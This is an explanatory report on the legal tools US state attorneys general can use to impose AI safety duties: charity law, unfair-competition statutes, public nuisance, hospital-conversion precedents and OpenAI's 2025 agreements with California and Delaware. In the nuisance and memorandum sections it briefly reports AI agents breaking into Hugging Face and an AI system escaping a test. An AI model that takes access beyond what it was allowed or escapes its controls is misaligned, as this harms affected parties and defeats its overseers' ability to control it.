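# Safety obligations that charities and state regulators can enforce on AI developers: the legal basis and its limits

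## The law of charities, consumer protection and public nuisance

In the United States, no general federal statute requires an AI developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Developers decide for themselves when a model is ready, whereas drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new medicine. State officials and advocacy groups who object to a developer's decision have turned to older laws that were not made with AI in mind. Charity law holds a nonprofit to its stated purpose, consumer-protection law forbids unfair and deceptive practices, and public nuisance law lets a government stop conduct that harms a whole community. The plaintiff is usually a state attorney general (AG), the state's chief law officer, who supervises its charities and enforces its consumer-protection statutes.

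OpenAI has drawn much of this attention, partly because a nonprofit controls it. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company for testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

Suppose an attorney general learns that a developer will release a model next month, and her own experts think the model is dangerous. She has no licence to withhold, so she must go to a judge, name a legal duty that the developer has broken or is about to break, and present evidence. She bears the burden of proof, so if the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can go ahead with the release. Under a licensing system, the developer would bear that burden, and the same doubt would keep the model off the market. Who bears the burden matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose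 AI models of their time, because even specialists disagree about their risks.

The law firm Orrick, in *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025), predicted that state attorneys general would use their consumer-protection powers to fill the gap as the Trump administration rolled back federal AI policy. The attorneys general of California and New Jersey had already published advisories on how their states' existing statutes apply to AI.

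### Charity law

A charity has no owners. Its founding documents state its charitable mission, and the law binds its assets and its directors' decisions to that mission. Nobody can later take the assets back or divert them to a more profitable use. In December 2024, when OpenAI was planning to restructure, a deputy to California's attorney general wrote to the company that its articles of incorporation left its assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

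The directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires attention and reasonable inquiry. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own or outsiders' interests ahead of the charity's, and in a charity it extends to the mission. According to a guide to state law by Independent Sector (2016), an association of nonprofits, California requires directors to act in good faith, in a way they believe to be best for the organisation, and with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person in a like position". This standard leaves directors considerable discretion. A board that studied a model's risks and took advice before approving a release has probably met it, even if the AG would have decided differently, and is in a much stronger position than a board that never asked about the risks.

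If the trustee of a private trust for two grandchildren spends the money on himself, the grandchildren can sue. The beneficiaries of a charity for the relief of the poor, or for the safe development of AI, are too numerous and too loosely defined to do the same, so the AG acts for them. OpenAI's nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware, is an extreme case. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice described the AG as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". California also gives directors and officers standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, for some breaches of a charity's trust. How much further private standing goes is contested, and the question became central in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI.

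California has put the AG's role into a statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code. The current text of *Government Code section 12598* on Public.Law gives the AG "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, for making charities comply with their articles of incorporation and for protecting their assets. The powers come in steps:

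- The AG may investigate a charity's transactions and relationships, under *California § 12588* (2026) on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.
- Without going to court, the office may issue a cease-and-desist order, or refuse, suspend or revoke a charity's registration, under the *Attorney General Regulations Regarding Administrative Enforcement* of the California Attorney General.
- The AG may sue to secure compliance, and the court can make the charity and the individual defendants pay the state's lawyers, auditors and experts. If the suit turns out to be frivolous, the court may award the charity its costs instead.

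The Act also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General therefore supervises the OpenAI Foundation, the Delaware nonprofit (formerly OpenAI, Inc.) that controls the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the office and OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025, states this jurisdiction before setting out any terms.

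The term "public benefit corporation" often causes confusion because it means a kind of charity in California's nonprofit statutes, but in Delaware's company law it means a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit (a PBC). OpenAI Group PBC, the business that sells ChatGPT, is the Delaware kind. The AG's charity powers apply to it chiefly through the nonprofit above it, and they give the AG no comparable power over a developer with no charity in its structure.

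The strongest charity-law remedy aimed at a person is removal from the board. For religious corporations, *Cal. Corporations Code § 9223* (Casemine, 2016) allows a court to remove a director for fraudulent acts and allows the AG to bring the case. Section 5223, its counterpart for ordinary charities, also covers gross abuse of authority and breach of a director's duties. However, both provisions concern California corporations, and the memorandum measures the duties of OpenAI's nonprofit directors by Delaware law. A California AG seeking to remove one of those directors would probably first have to argue about which state's rules govern.

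Charity law does require advance permission in one area. A California charity cannot become a business corporation without the Attorney General's written consent, and the Attorney General's guidance makes that consent conditional on the charity transferring all its charitable assets to another charity. A charity that dissolves must notify the Attorney General. These rules protect property and do not cover products, so a nonprofit does not need consent under them to release an AI model.

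### Consumer-protection law

Most developers are ordinary companies, so consumer-protection law matters more for them than charity law. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, which its AG chiefly enforces. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them, such as a claim that a product has passed a test that nobody ran. A practice can be unfair even without a false statement if its benefits do not justify the harm it does to people. The wording of these statutes varies by state. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under that state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and under common law, which judges develop through their decisions.

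California's version is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. Despite the name, it is not mainly about rivalry between firms. Its definition, in *Business and Professions Code section 17200*, on Public.Law, covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" as well as misleading advertising. Because of the "or", a plaintiff needs only one of the three:

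- The unlawful branch borrows from other law. If a business breaks some other statute, say one against breaking into computers, the UCL generally turns that breach into unfair competition with remedies of its own.
- The unfair branch needs no other broken statute. California's courts have never agreed on a single test for it in consumer cases. Some judges weigh the harm to the victims against the usefulness of the practice, while others ask whether the practice offends a policy that the legislature has already written into a specific law. An AG who attacks reckless AI testing would much prefer the weighing test, since there may be no specific law to point to.
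- The fraudulent branch asks whether members of the public are likely to be deceived. This is easier to prove than fraud in the ordinary sense, because an AG need not show that the company meant to deceive or that any particular person believed the claim and lost money.

Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009) collects the enforcement provisions of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The attorney general and certain local prosecutors may sue on behalf of the public, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property through the practice they challenge. Both can seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) and restitution (the return of money or property the business took through the practice). Neither can get damages for the harm itself. If a model helped a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not recover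 its losses under the UCL.

Only public officials can collect civil penalties, of up to $2,500 per violation. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, and judges have some freedom in deciding. A false safety claim on a company's website might count as a single violation, or as one for each customer who relied on it. With a million such customers, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. In its suit against OpenAI, California also seeks disgorgement, which IBTimes UK describes as giving up profits from the alleged misconduct (*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

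An attorney general who is worried about next month's release can seek an injunction before any harm occurs. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a court can enjoin anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition (*Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code §§ 17200 through 17210*, SLIHCQ Database). This is the closest the law comes to approval in advance, and the attorney general must still prove that the planned conduct would be unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

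Nonprofits can also try suing under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) if they meet its loss requirement. In November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. An attorney general can combine the UCL with charity law, since section 12598 of the Government Code lists the UCL among the tools for enforcing charitable trusts.

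### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as blocking a highway or poisoning a river, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. The *2009 California Civil Code* (Justia, 2009) defines a nuisance to include anything injurious to health, and anything that obstructs the free use of property in a way that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or neighbourhood, or a considerable number of people, at the same time.

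This language is broad, and litigants have tried to apply it to much more than rivers and roads. In a case about the Projection Room Theater, the Supreme Court of California considered the argument that a cinema's operations were a public nuisance under the general statutes. Almost any large business does some harm to somebody, so courts require the interference to be both substantial and unreasonable, and they decide what is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. In an AI case the weighing could go either way. A developer will point to benefits for medicine, science and the defence of computer networks. The state has a better chance if it challenges something narrow, such as running a test without monitoring, because leaving out the monitoring has almost no social value.

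Abatement is the legal term for ending a nuisance. If a factory's waste fouls a river, a fishery that sues for damages is paid for the catch it lost, and the factory may continue the discharge if it can afford to pay. In abatement, the court orders the factory to stop the discharge and perhaps to clean the river. This may cost far more than the damages, but the money goes into removing the hazard, and the government need not add up what each person has lost.

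Under California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 731* on Public.Law, a person whose property or personal enjoyment is harmed by a nuisance can seek an injunction and damages, while district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys can sue in the name of the people to abate a public nuisance. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person, according to the sections on public nuisances in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009). Hugging Face, the AI hosting platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, might qualify, but a citizen who is only alarmed would not. The same sections let any public officer authorized by law abate a public nuisance. Bonta relies on that provision, section 3494, in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

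Because abatement is forward-looking, the government has to show a continuing condition, which a claim for damages would not require. A polluted river stays polluted until someone cleans it, but an AI system that escaped from a test in July may be under control by August, and the developer will then argue that there is nothing left to abate. The government could answer by showing, for example, that the developer still runs similar tests with similar gaps.

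The table sets out the three bodies of law side by side, with California's rules as the model.

| | Who may sue | What the plaintiff must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity law | The AG; directors and officers of the charity for some claims | Directors diverted assets from the mission, or broke their duty of care or loyalty | Injunction; return of diverted assets; removal of directors; payment of the AG's costs |
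| Consumer protection (UCL) | The AG and certain local prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money or property | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | Injunction; restitution; for public officials only, civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance | The AG and local government lawyers; private plaintiffs with a special injury | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Abatement; injunction; damages for private plaintiffs only |

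### Three kinds of obligation

The same facts can support claims under all three headings, so a practical question is what a developer would have to do to comply. For example, a developer's website might promise that outside experts test every model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, but the company might skip the test when a competitor is about to launch.

A company that publicly promises to test its models for safety, and then doesn't, has broken an obligation to tell the truth about safety. This is the easiest claim to prove, because the evidence is a public statement and a missing test, and the court need not decide how dangerous the model is. It is also the easiest obligation to escape, because the company can either resume testing or delete the promise. A developer that never claimed much about safety is at little risk from this kind of claim, which gives companies an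 awkward incentive to say less.

The company may also have broken an obligation to avoid causing unreasonable harm. This duty does not depend on what the company said, so deleting a web page does not remove it. When Bonta announced his suit, he said, "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place," as Mint reported in *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The main routes are the unfair branch of the UCL and the law of public nuisance, which both apply to any developer, whatever its corporate form. A breach is much harder to prove, because someone has to persuade a judge that the risk was real, that the missing safeguard would have reduced it, and that the benefits of going ahead did not outweigh it. If the model has not yet hurt anyone, all of these points have to be argued from forecasts.

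Few companies have an obligation to put safety before profit, but OpenAI does, at least on paper. In the California memorandum, it committed the PBC's board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Delaware's AG obtained the same commitment. The directors therefore may not weigh a safety test against the cost of a late launch, as an ordinary company's directors may. If OpenAI skipped the test to beat a competitor, that decision could breach the commitment even if the model proved harmless. The memorandum also confirms that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can halt a release.

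The breadth of OpenAI's mission weakens this obligation. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity, and safe development is only part of that. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A director who sincerely believes that can vote to release a risky model and say that she put the mission first. To defeat her in court, an AG would need evidence of the board's actual motives, such as minutes, emails or a launch date set before the safety review began.

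## How attorneys general enforced charitable purposes before AI

Judges were deciding how far a charity's stated purpose binds its board long before anyone asked what OpenAI's mission requires. Many of the disputes concerned hospitals and health insurers, whose buildings and businesses were worth a lot of money to others.

### Queen of Angels and the rule against abandoning a purpose

Queen of Angels Hospital was a Catholic charity in Los Angeles that had run a hospital since 1927. In 1971, after a period of financial trouble, its board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years. The rent was at least $800,000 a year for the first two years and $1 million a year after that. The board planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people in east and south central Los Angeles. It then sued California's attorney general to establish that the plan was lawful.

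The charity had a reasonable argument that free clinics fell within its purposes. Its articles of incorporation listed several, including medical treatment "of every kind and character" and acts of Christian charity among the sick. The trial court approved the lease, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 1977 in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*.

The judges read the articles as a whole. The corporation's name contained the word "hospital", its list of purposes didn't mention clinics, and the other listed activities, such as training nurses, implied that it ran a hospital. The judges also considered the charity's conduct. It had operated a hospital for 44 years, told the tax authorities that this was its business, and asked the public for donations on the same basis. It could therefore add clinics and pay for them from the hospital's income, but it could not give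 up the hospital.

The judges were willing to assume that the clinics would be a good use of the money, but held that this made no difference. They relied on an earlier case about a college of osteopathy whose trustees wanted to teach mainstream medicine instead. Nobody had suggested that mainstream medicine was less worth teaching, but California's Supreme Court let the challenge go ahead because the question was whether the college's articles authorised the change. Like any charity in its position, Queen of Angels could keep the hospital and its assets, or give up both and pass the assets to the successors named in its articles, the first of which was a hospital in Santa Barbara.

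The appeal judges also rejected a pension deal. The order of nuns that had supplied the hospital's sisters claimed $16 million for their past work, and the board settled by promising $200 a month for every sister in the order over 70, including those who had never worked at Queen of Angels. The payments would have cost $309,600 in the first year. The trial court had found that the nuns made the claim in good faith but had no reasonable basis for it. The appeal judges agreed that the board could not spend charitable money on the settlement, even though both sides had good intentions.

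### The Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital

Before a charity can sell all or nearly all of its assets, section 511 of New York's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law requires it to satisfy a court that the terms are fair and reasonable and that the sale will promote the charity's purposes. The attorney general is automatically a party to the case.

Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, which dated from 1869, was among the country's leading specialty hospitals and owned three buildings on the Upper East Side. In January 1999 Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center made an unsolicited offer for the buildings. The hospital's board hired an investment bank to advise on the hospital's future and promised it 1% of the value of any deal. The bank advised that the hospital had no value as a business, and on 22 February the board voted to sell. In May it accepted $41 million from Sloan Kettering and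 a property developer, although its own appraisers had valued the property at $46 million to $55 million. Sloan Kettering wanted one building for breast cancer care, and the developer planned to build apartments on the rest of the site.

The board argued in its defence that the hospital was losing money and that the proceeds would pay for diagnostic and treatment centres in poor neighbourhoods. It called this a return to the hospital's original mission and pointed out that New York's health law counts such centres as hospitals.

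In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), Justice Bernard Fried of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, refused to approve the sale after a 13-day hearing. He found that the offer came before the new mission. The board had no study of the treatment centres until the state's health department asked for a business plan, months after the vote to sell. Two directors did not know that the bank would earn its 1% only if a deal went through. Meanwhile, two hospital groups wanted to keep the hospital open. Lenox Hill offered at least $3 million a year for ten years. Continuum offered to guarantee the hospital's losses for five years, but the bank never told the board about the guarantee.

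Fried held that directors owe a charity a "duty of obedience" to its purpose. They must first try to preserve the mission and may turn away from it only as "a carefully chosen option of last resort". The hospital survived, and in February 2000 Fried approved a plan for Lenox Hill to take it over and keep it open at the same address, as he recounted in the New York Supreme Court's *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear, & Throat Hosp* (2006).

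The hospital's doctors had tried to stop the same sale in May 1999, but Fried dismissed their suit. He ruled that they lacked standing, and added that he could not call the board's decision irrational or in bad faith. Six months later he rejected the sale. By then he had heard much more evidence, and the legal test was different. The doctors would have had to show that the board had acted irrationally or in bad faith, whereas section 511 required the board to show that the sale served the hospital's mission.

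### Blue Cross of California and the conversion foundations

A charity can leave the charitable sector if it pays to do so. California requires a converting charity to pass on the full value of its business, which the new company can pay over time. About 25 companies had converted this way when the Los Angeles Times (1993) described the rule. The recipient is usually a new grant-making body, known as a conversion foundation.

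Blue Cross of California was a nonprofit health insurer that had moved most of its private coverage into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, in which it kept an 80% stake. The state's Commissioner of Corporations, rather than the AG, was in charge of the case. Blue Cross first proposed to give a foundation $100 million, according to Consumer Reports. The commissioner refused, and his department hired its own consultants to value the company. Blue Cross eventually agreed to hand over all of its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion. These went in cash and shares to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

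The commissioner had leverage over WellPoint. He could have blocked its planned $1.89 billion merger, though few people expected him to, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. In September 1995 he approved the merger together with the charity plan, which let his department reject six nominees to the foundations' boards. The merger then collapsed, leaving the charities in doubt (Los Angeles Times, *Health Giants' Deal Off*). By February 1996 the two companies had a replacement plan, with a combined endowment of about $3 billion for the foundations (Los Angeles Times, *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan*, 1996), and the conversion went through that summer.

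WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, later told the magazine *Governing* that the charities had been "the beneficiaries of our good performance". He had a point about who did the work, but the rule depends on who owned the business, and a charity owned it. In Nevada, the Blue Cross plan joined Colorado's in 1996, and state regulators did not value it before its assets left the state. Nevada got $1.5 million when the Colorado plan later became a for-profit company. California, by contrast, ended up with more than 20 health conversion foundations holding over $7 billion, according to *Health Philanthropy*, from the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy.

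### New York's case against the National Rifle Association

The National Rifle Association (NRA) has been a New York nonprofit since 1871, founded to improve its members' marksmanship (New York Law Journal, *Business Divorce and Judicial Dissolution Cases of 2022*, 2024). In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued it over its executives' spending, including trips to the Bahamas and an African safari. She asked the court to dissolve the NRA and direct its assets to charitable uses consistent with its mission (Nonprofit Issues, *NY AG May Not Sue to Dissolve National Rifle Association*). The NRA replied that she was trying to silence five million members because of what a few insiders had done.

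In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the claims seeking to dissolve the NRA. In his opinion, available on FindLaw, he accepted that the alleged misconduct could justify other remedies. But he held that it had mainly harmed the NRA itself, its members and its donors, and that dissolution, a "corporate death penalty", required harm to the public. He also worried about the members' rights of speech and assembly, and wrote that dissolution "should be the last option, not the first", as Courthouse News Service reported.

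A jury decided the claims about money in February 2024, after a six-week trial. It found that Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA for decades, and Wilson Phillips, its former finance chief, had used the organisation's funds for personal gain (JURIST's *New York jury finds NRA executives liable for $6.35M for corruption* (2024)). It also found that the NRA had mishandled charitable funds and broken the state's whistleblower laws. The jurors found that the NRA's general counsel had made false statements in official filings, but they saw no cause to remove him and awarded no damages against him, according to the ABA Journal.

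Cohen decided the other remedies himself. James wanted an outside monitor to oversee the NRA, but Cohen refused in July 2024, saying that a monitor would mean "long, awkward and potentially speech-chilling government involvement in a political organization" (Scharf 2024, *NRA Avoids Compliance Monitor In NY AG Case*). His final judgment in December was milder. He ordered 13 governance reforms, refused seven others, and told LaPierre to repay $4.35 million and Phillips $2 million, with interest at 9% a year (Insurance Journal 2024). The NRA had to change its board elections and hire a court-approved consultant to advise on compliance. Anyone who had sat on its audit committee between 2014 and 2022 could not serve on it again (ABA Journal, *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*).

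LaPierre appealed, arguing that a law requiring him to "account for" his conduct did not allow a jury to make him pay damages. On 2 June 2026 the appeal judges rejected this argument and upheld both the repayment and a ten-year ban on holding any fiduciary post at the NRA, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### From assets to safety

None of the four cases gave an official the power to decide how safely a charity must do its work. The judges in the hospital cases ruled on whether a hospital could close and had no reason to rule on its surgery or infection control, which other agencies oversaw. California's Department of Public Health licenses hospitals, and the Manhattan board needed approval from New York's health department to close its hospital. No such agency licenses frontier AI, so an AG who used charity law to police safety would be doing a job that earlier AGs could leave to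 other agencies.

The nearest thing to a precedent is the conditions that attorneys general place on hospital deals. In its decision on the affiliation between Huntington Memorial Hospital in Pasadena and Cedars-Sinai, the California Attorney General (2020) imposed conditions that bound future owners and operators for ten years. Such conditions usually require a hospital to keep particular services open, such as an emergency room. When Tenet, a for-profit chain, bought Queen of Angels, it agreed to build a new $4 million emergency room and to survey local health needs every year, according to California Healthline's *TENET*. These terms shape what a hospital does, but California's Attorney General can impose them only because the legislature passed a statute on the sale and transfer of nonprofit health facilities, and no similar statute covers AI models.

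A broad purpose is also harder to enforce than a narrow one. Anyone can check whether a building is still a hospital, and both sides in the Queen of Angels case agreed that a clinic was not equivalent to one. OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity doesn't require any particular activity to continue, so a director could defend almost any release decision as serving it. An AG might narrow the mission with the method from Queen of Angels, by collecting what the charity told donors and tax authorities about safety. But the judges in that case thought Queen's articles were clear enough without the extra evidence. A court may be reluctant to base a specific duty on fundraising letters when the founding document is vague.

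The best case for extending these precedents rests on how Fried examined the Manhattan board. He asked whether the directors had studied the plan before they voted, whether their adviser stood to gain from it, and whether anyone had told them about the alternatives. He did not have to decide whether treatment centres were better medicine than a specialty hospital. A court could ask the same questions about the release of an AI model. Suppose a nonprofit's board approves a launch on the advice of executives whose shares will rise as a result, and nobody shows the directors a failed safety test. A judge could find that the directors had neglected the mission without ruling on how dangerous the model was. The remedy might resemble the one in the NRA judgment, with new rules for committees and a consultant to check that the board follows them. Cohen's main reason for refusing dissolution would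 also be weaker, since an unsafe model could hurt people with no connection to the organisation.

However, Fried could test the board's decision only because the hospital needed his permission to sell, and a nonprofit needs no such permission to release a model. The law defers to directors on ordinary decisions, as Fried did to this same board in May 1999. An AG who challenged a release would have the standing that the doctors lacked, but she would still have to overcome that deference. Politics is also a problem. If an AG could enforce her own view of what benefits humanity, she could supervise almost anything the charity did, and her successor might decide that the mission called for faster releases. Cohen worried about government involvement partly because of political speech, but the prospect of a "long, awkward" entanglement would be at least as real for a monitor who had to keep up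 with frontier AI research.

These objections look decisive against an attorney general who wants a judge to write a testing standard, but they are much weaker against one who can prove that the board's decision resulted from a conflict of interest or plain neglect. An official whose approval a charity needs can also bargain for more than a court would order, as Blue Cross found. OpenAI's recapitalization put the attorneys general of California and Delaware in a similar position in 2025.

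## The 2025 agreements between OpenAI and two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it was considering ending the nonprofit's control of its business. Since 2019 it had run that business through a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board oversaw. Under the new plan the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit would own part of it without controlling it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). In the recapitalization that OpenAI carried out in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead kept control of the PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments in return for not objecting.

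### How the plan changed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. That December, California's office wrote to OpenAI to ask what the nonprofit's assets were worth and how the restructuring would work. The office wanted an answer by 8 January, the reporter Khari Johnson found.

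In April 2025 more than 50 organisations, led by LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring. Using Blue Cross of California as their model, they asked him to value the nonprofit's assets and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. Fortune reported that former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, signed another letter against the plan. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen objected to a version that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

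On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its lawyers replied to the petition ten days later in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They argued that the petitioners were attacking a conversion that was no longer planned, and that the cases about nonprofit health providers depended on a California statute about health facilities. They also argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its shares in the business, and that nobody had diverted those. They declined to argue about the reach of Bonta's authority or whether California or Delaware law applied while OpenAI was cooperating with both attorneys general's offices.

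The lawyers were right about the statute, but their point is weaker against the Queen of Angels decision, which rested on the charity's own articles. A nonprofit that founded a laboratory to develop safe AI and then gave up control of it would have faced a similar question about its purpose. OpenAI avoided most of that argument by keeping its nonprofit in control.

OpenAI used to warn investors that its duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit. The directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the mission against other interests, as OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged in their reply. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an investigative post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took this as a sign that the nonprofit would appear to keep control but have less of it in practice.

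The two attorneys general never had to prove any of this in court. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged users to kill themselves, they wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, MLex reported. Later that month, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about children's safety, according to Insurance Journal. The Japanese investor SoftBank had led a $40 billion funding round and could reduce its share if OpenAI did not change its structure by the end of the year. A lawsuit could have delayed the change past that date even if OpenAI won, and that risk probably gave the attorneys general more leverage than the strength of their legal case.

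OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the California memorandum on 27 October, and Jennings announced her decision the next day. The Foundation received about 26% of the PBC, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. It will get more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. In exchange, it gave up the old caps on investors' profits, which would have sent any excess to the nonprofit.

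### The safety clauses

The California Attorney General's memorandum has 28 numbered clauses and a preamble that partly covers the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state. Clause 3 gives the PBC the same mission as the Foundation. Clause 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only that mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against shareholders' and other interests as they usually would.

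A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum doesn't define. If the PBC's board cut the budget for monitoring AI agents during tests to buy more chips, the directors could call this a spending decision, in which they may properly consider profit. Bonta could reasonably argue that it was a safety decision, because clause 8 covers all safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", but he would have to win that argument before the stricter rule applied.

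Clause 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) within the Foundation and entitles it to "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. A separate contract between the Foundation and the PBC is to set out the details. The memorandum specifies little about that contract's terms, except that the right should match OpenAI's practice before the recapitalization. OpenAI must send the contract and any material amendments to the attorney general, but it does not have to publish them. The memorandum does not specify whether the committee must approve every new model or only those that the company's staff refer to it.

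Under clause 10, the committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, and may attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as the PBC's directors. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first chair under the agreement.

Clause 11 confirms that the SSC can require extra precautions or halt a release, even if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". AI developers set their own thresholds. A model crosses one when it becomes capable enough at a dangerous task, such as breaking into computer networks, and it then needs stronger safeguards. However, no clause specifies when the committee must halt a release. It could approve a model that had failed every safety test, and OpenAI would still have complied with clause 11, because the committee had the power to halt the release and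 chose not to use it.

Clause 12 is weaker. It says OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but it names no measure and sets no standard. OpenAI could probably comply with parental controls that most teenagers know how to bypass. The clause is a modest result given the tone of the September letter.

### Meetings and notice

Clause 18 gives the attorney general's office regular access to the company. Senior people from the PBC must be available to meet the office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations". With most companies, an attorney general would normally have to open an investigation to get this kind of access. But the clause does not mention safety incidents or set a deadline for reporting them.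 If an AI agent escaped from a test the day after a quarterly meeting, OpenAI might argue that it could wait until the next meeting to report it.

Under clause 19 the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a change to the PBC's charter that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights attached to its special shares
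- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The release of a model is not on the list. Under clause 20, the notice counts only if it includes all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable cost of the attorney general's review, including any outside experts. The attorney general cannot veto a change. If she objects, she must persuade a judge to block it, as she would without the memorandum, but the notice gives her three weeks to prepare.

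The table separates OpenAI's duties under the main clauses from the choices it keeps.

| Subject (clauses) | What OpenAI must do | What OpenAI still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Release of models (9, 11) | Keep a committee with authority to halt releases; notify the AG before any material change to that authority | Whether to halt a particular release |
| Safety decisions of the PBC's board (8) | Ignore stockholders' interests | What the mission requires |
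| Teenagers and other users (12) | Continue to take measures against risks | Which measures, and how strict |
| Information (17, 18) | Report publicly on the mission at least once a year; attend meetings; give the AG timely information | How much detail to publish |
| Control of the PBC (2, 19) | Give 21 days' notice of the listed changes | Whether to make them, unless a court intervenes |
| Directors (14, 15) | Within a year, have one more director who serves only on the Foundation's board; keep a majority of independent directors at the PBC | Whom to appoint, and who counts as independent |

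### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments as Bonta. Her office's announcement lists the Foundation's control of the PBC, the PBC's identical mission, the rule on safety decisions and the SSC's power to halt releases. California's memorandum adds clauses on teenagers, the headquarters and the schedule of meetings. It also sets the notice period at 21 days, while Delaware's announcement refers only to "advance notice" of significant changes in governance.

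The legal form also differs. California has a signed agreement with promises on both sides, while Delaware's attorney general decided not to object on condition that OpenAI made the commitments. According to Obsolete, both offices reserved the right to go to court over any dispute.

Jennings may find it easier than Bonta to use that right. Delaware law governs the directors' duties, so Bonta would have to argue another state's law in San Francisco. Jennings could sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, whose judges regularly hear disputes about directors' duties.

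"I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit," Jennings said in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, adding that she hoped it would not come to that. Her office and California's planned to monitor the company every quarter. She also expected a safety expert on the nonprofit's side to report any problem immediately. That may happen, but neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's published list requires a director to report anything to the state.

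### What would count as a breach

The California memorandum doesn't list breaches or penalties, so a judge would have to decide both. The attorney general could easily prove some breaches, such as OpenAI moving its headquarters to Texas without notice or abolishing the SSC's power to halt releases.

Disputes about a particular model would be harder. If the PBC released a model after the SSC had ordered a halt, it would violate the SSC's approval right under clause 9. If the SSC had approved the model when it should not have, the attorney general would have a much weaker case. She would have to rely on clause 5, which restates the fiduciary duties of the Foundation's directors, and prove that the committee's members had been careless or disloyal.

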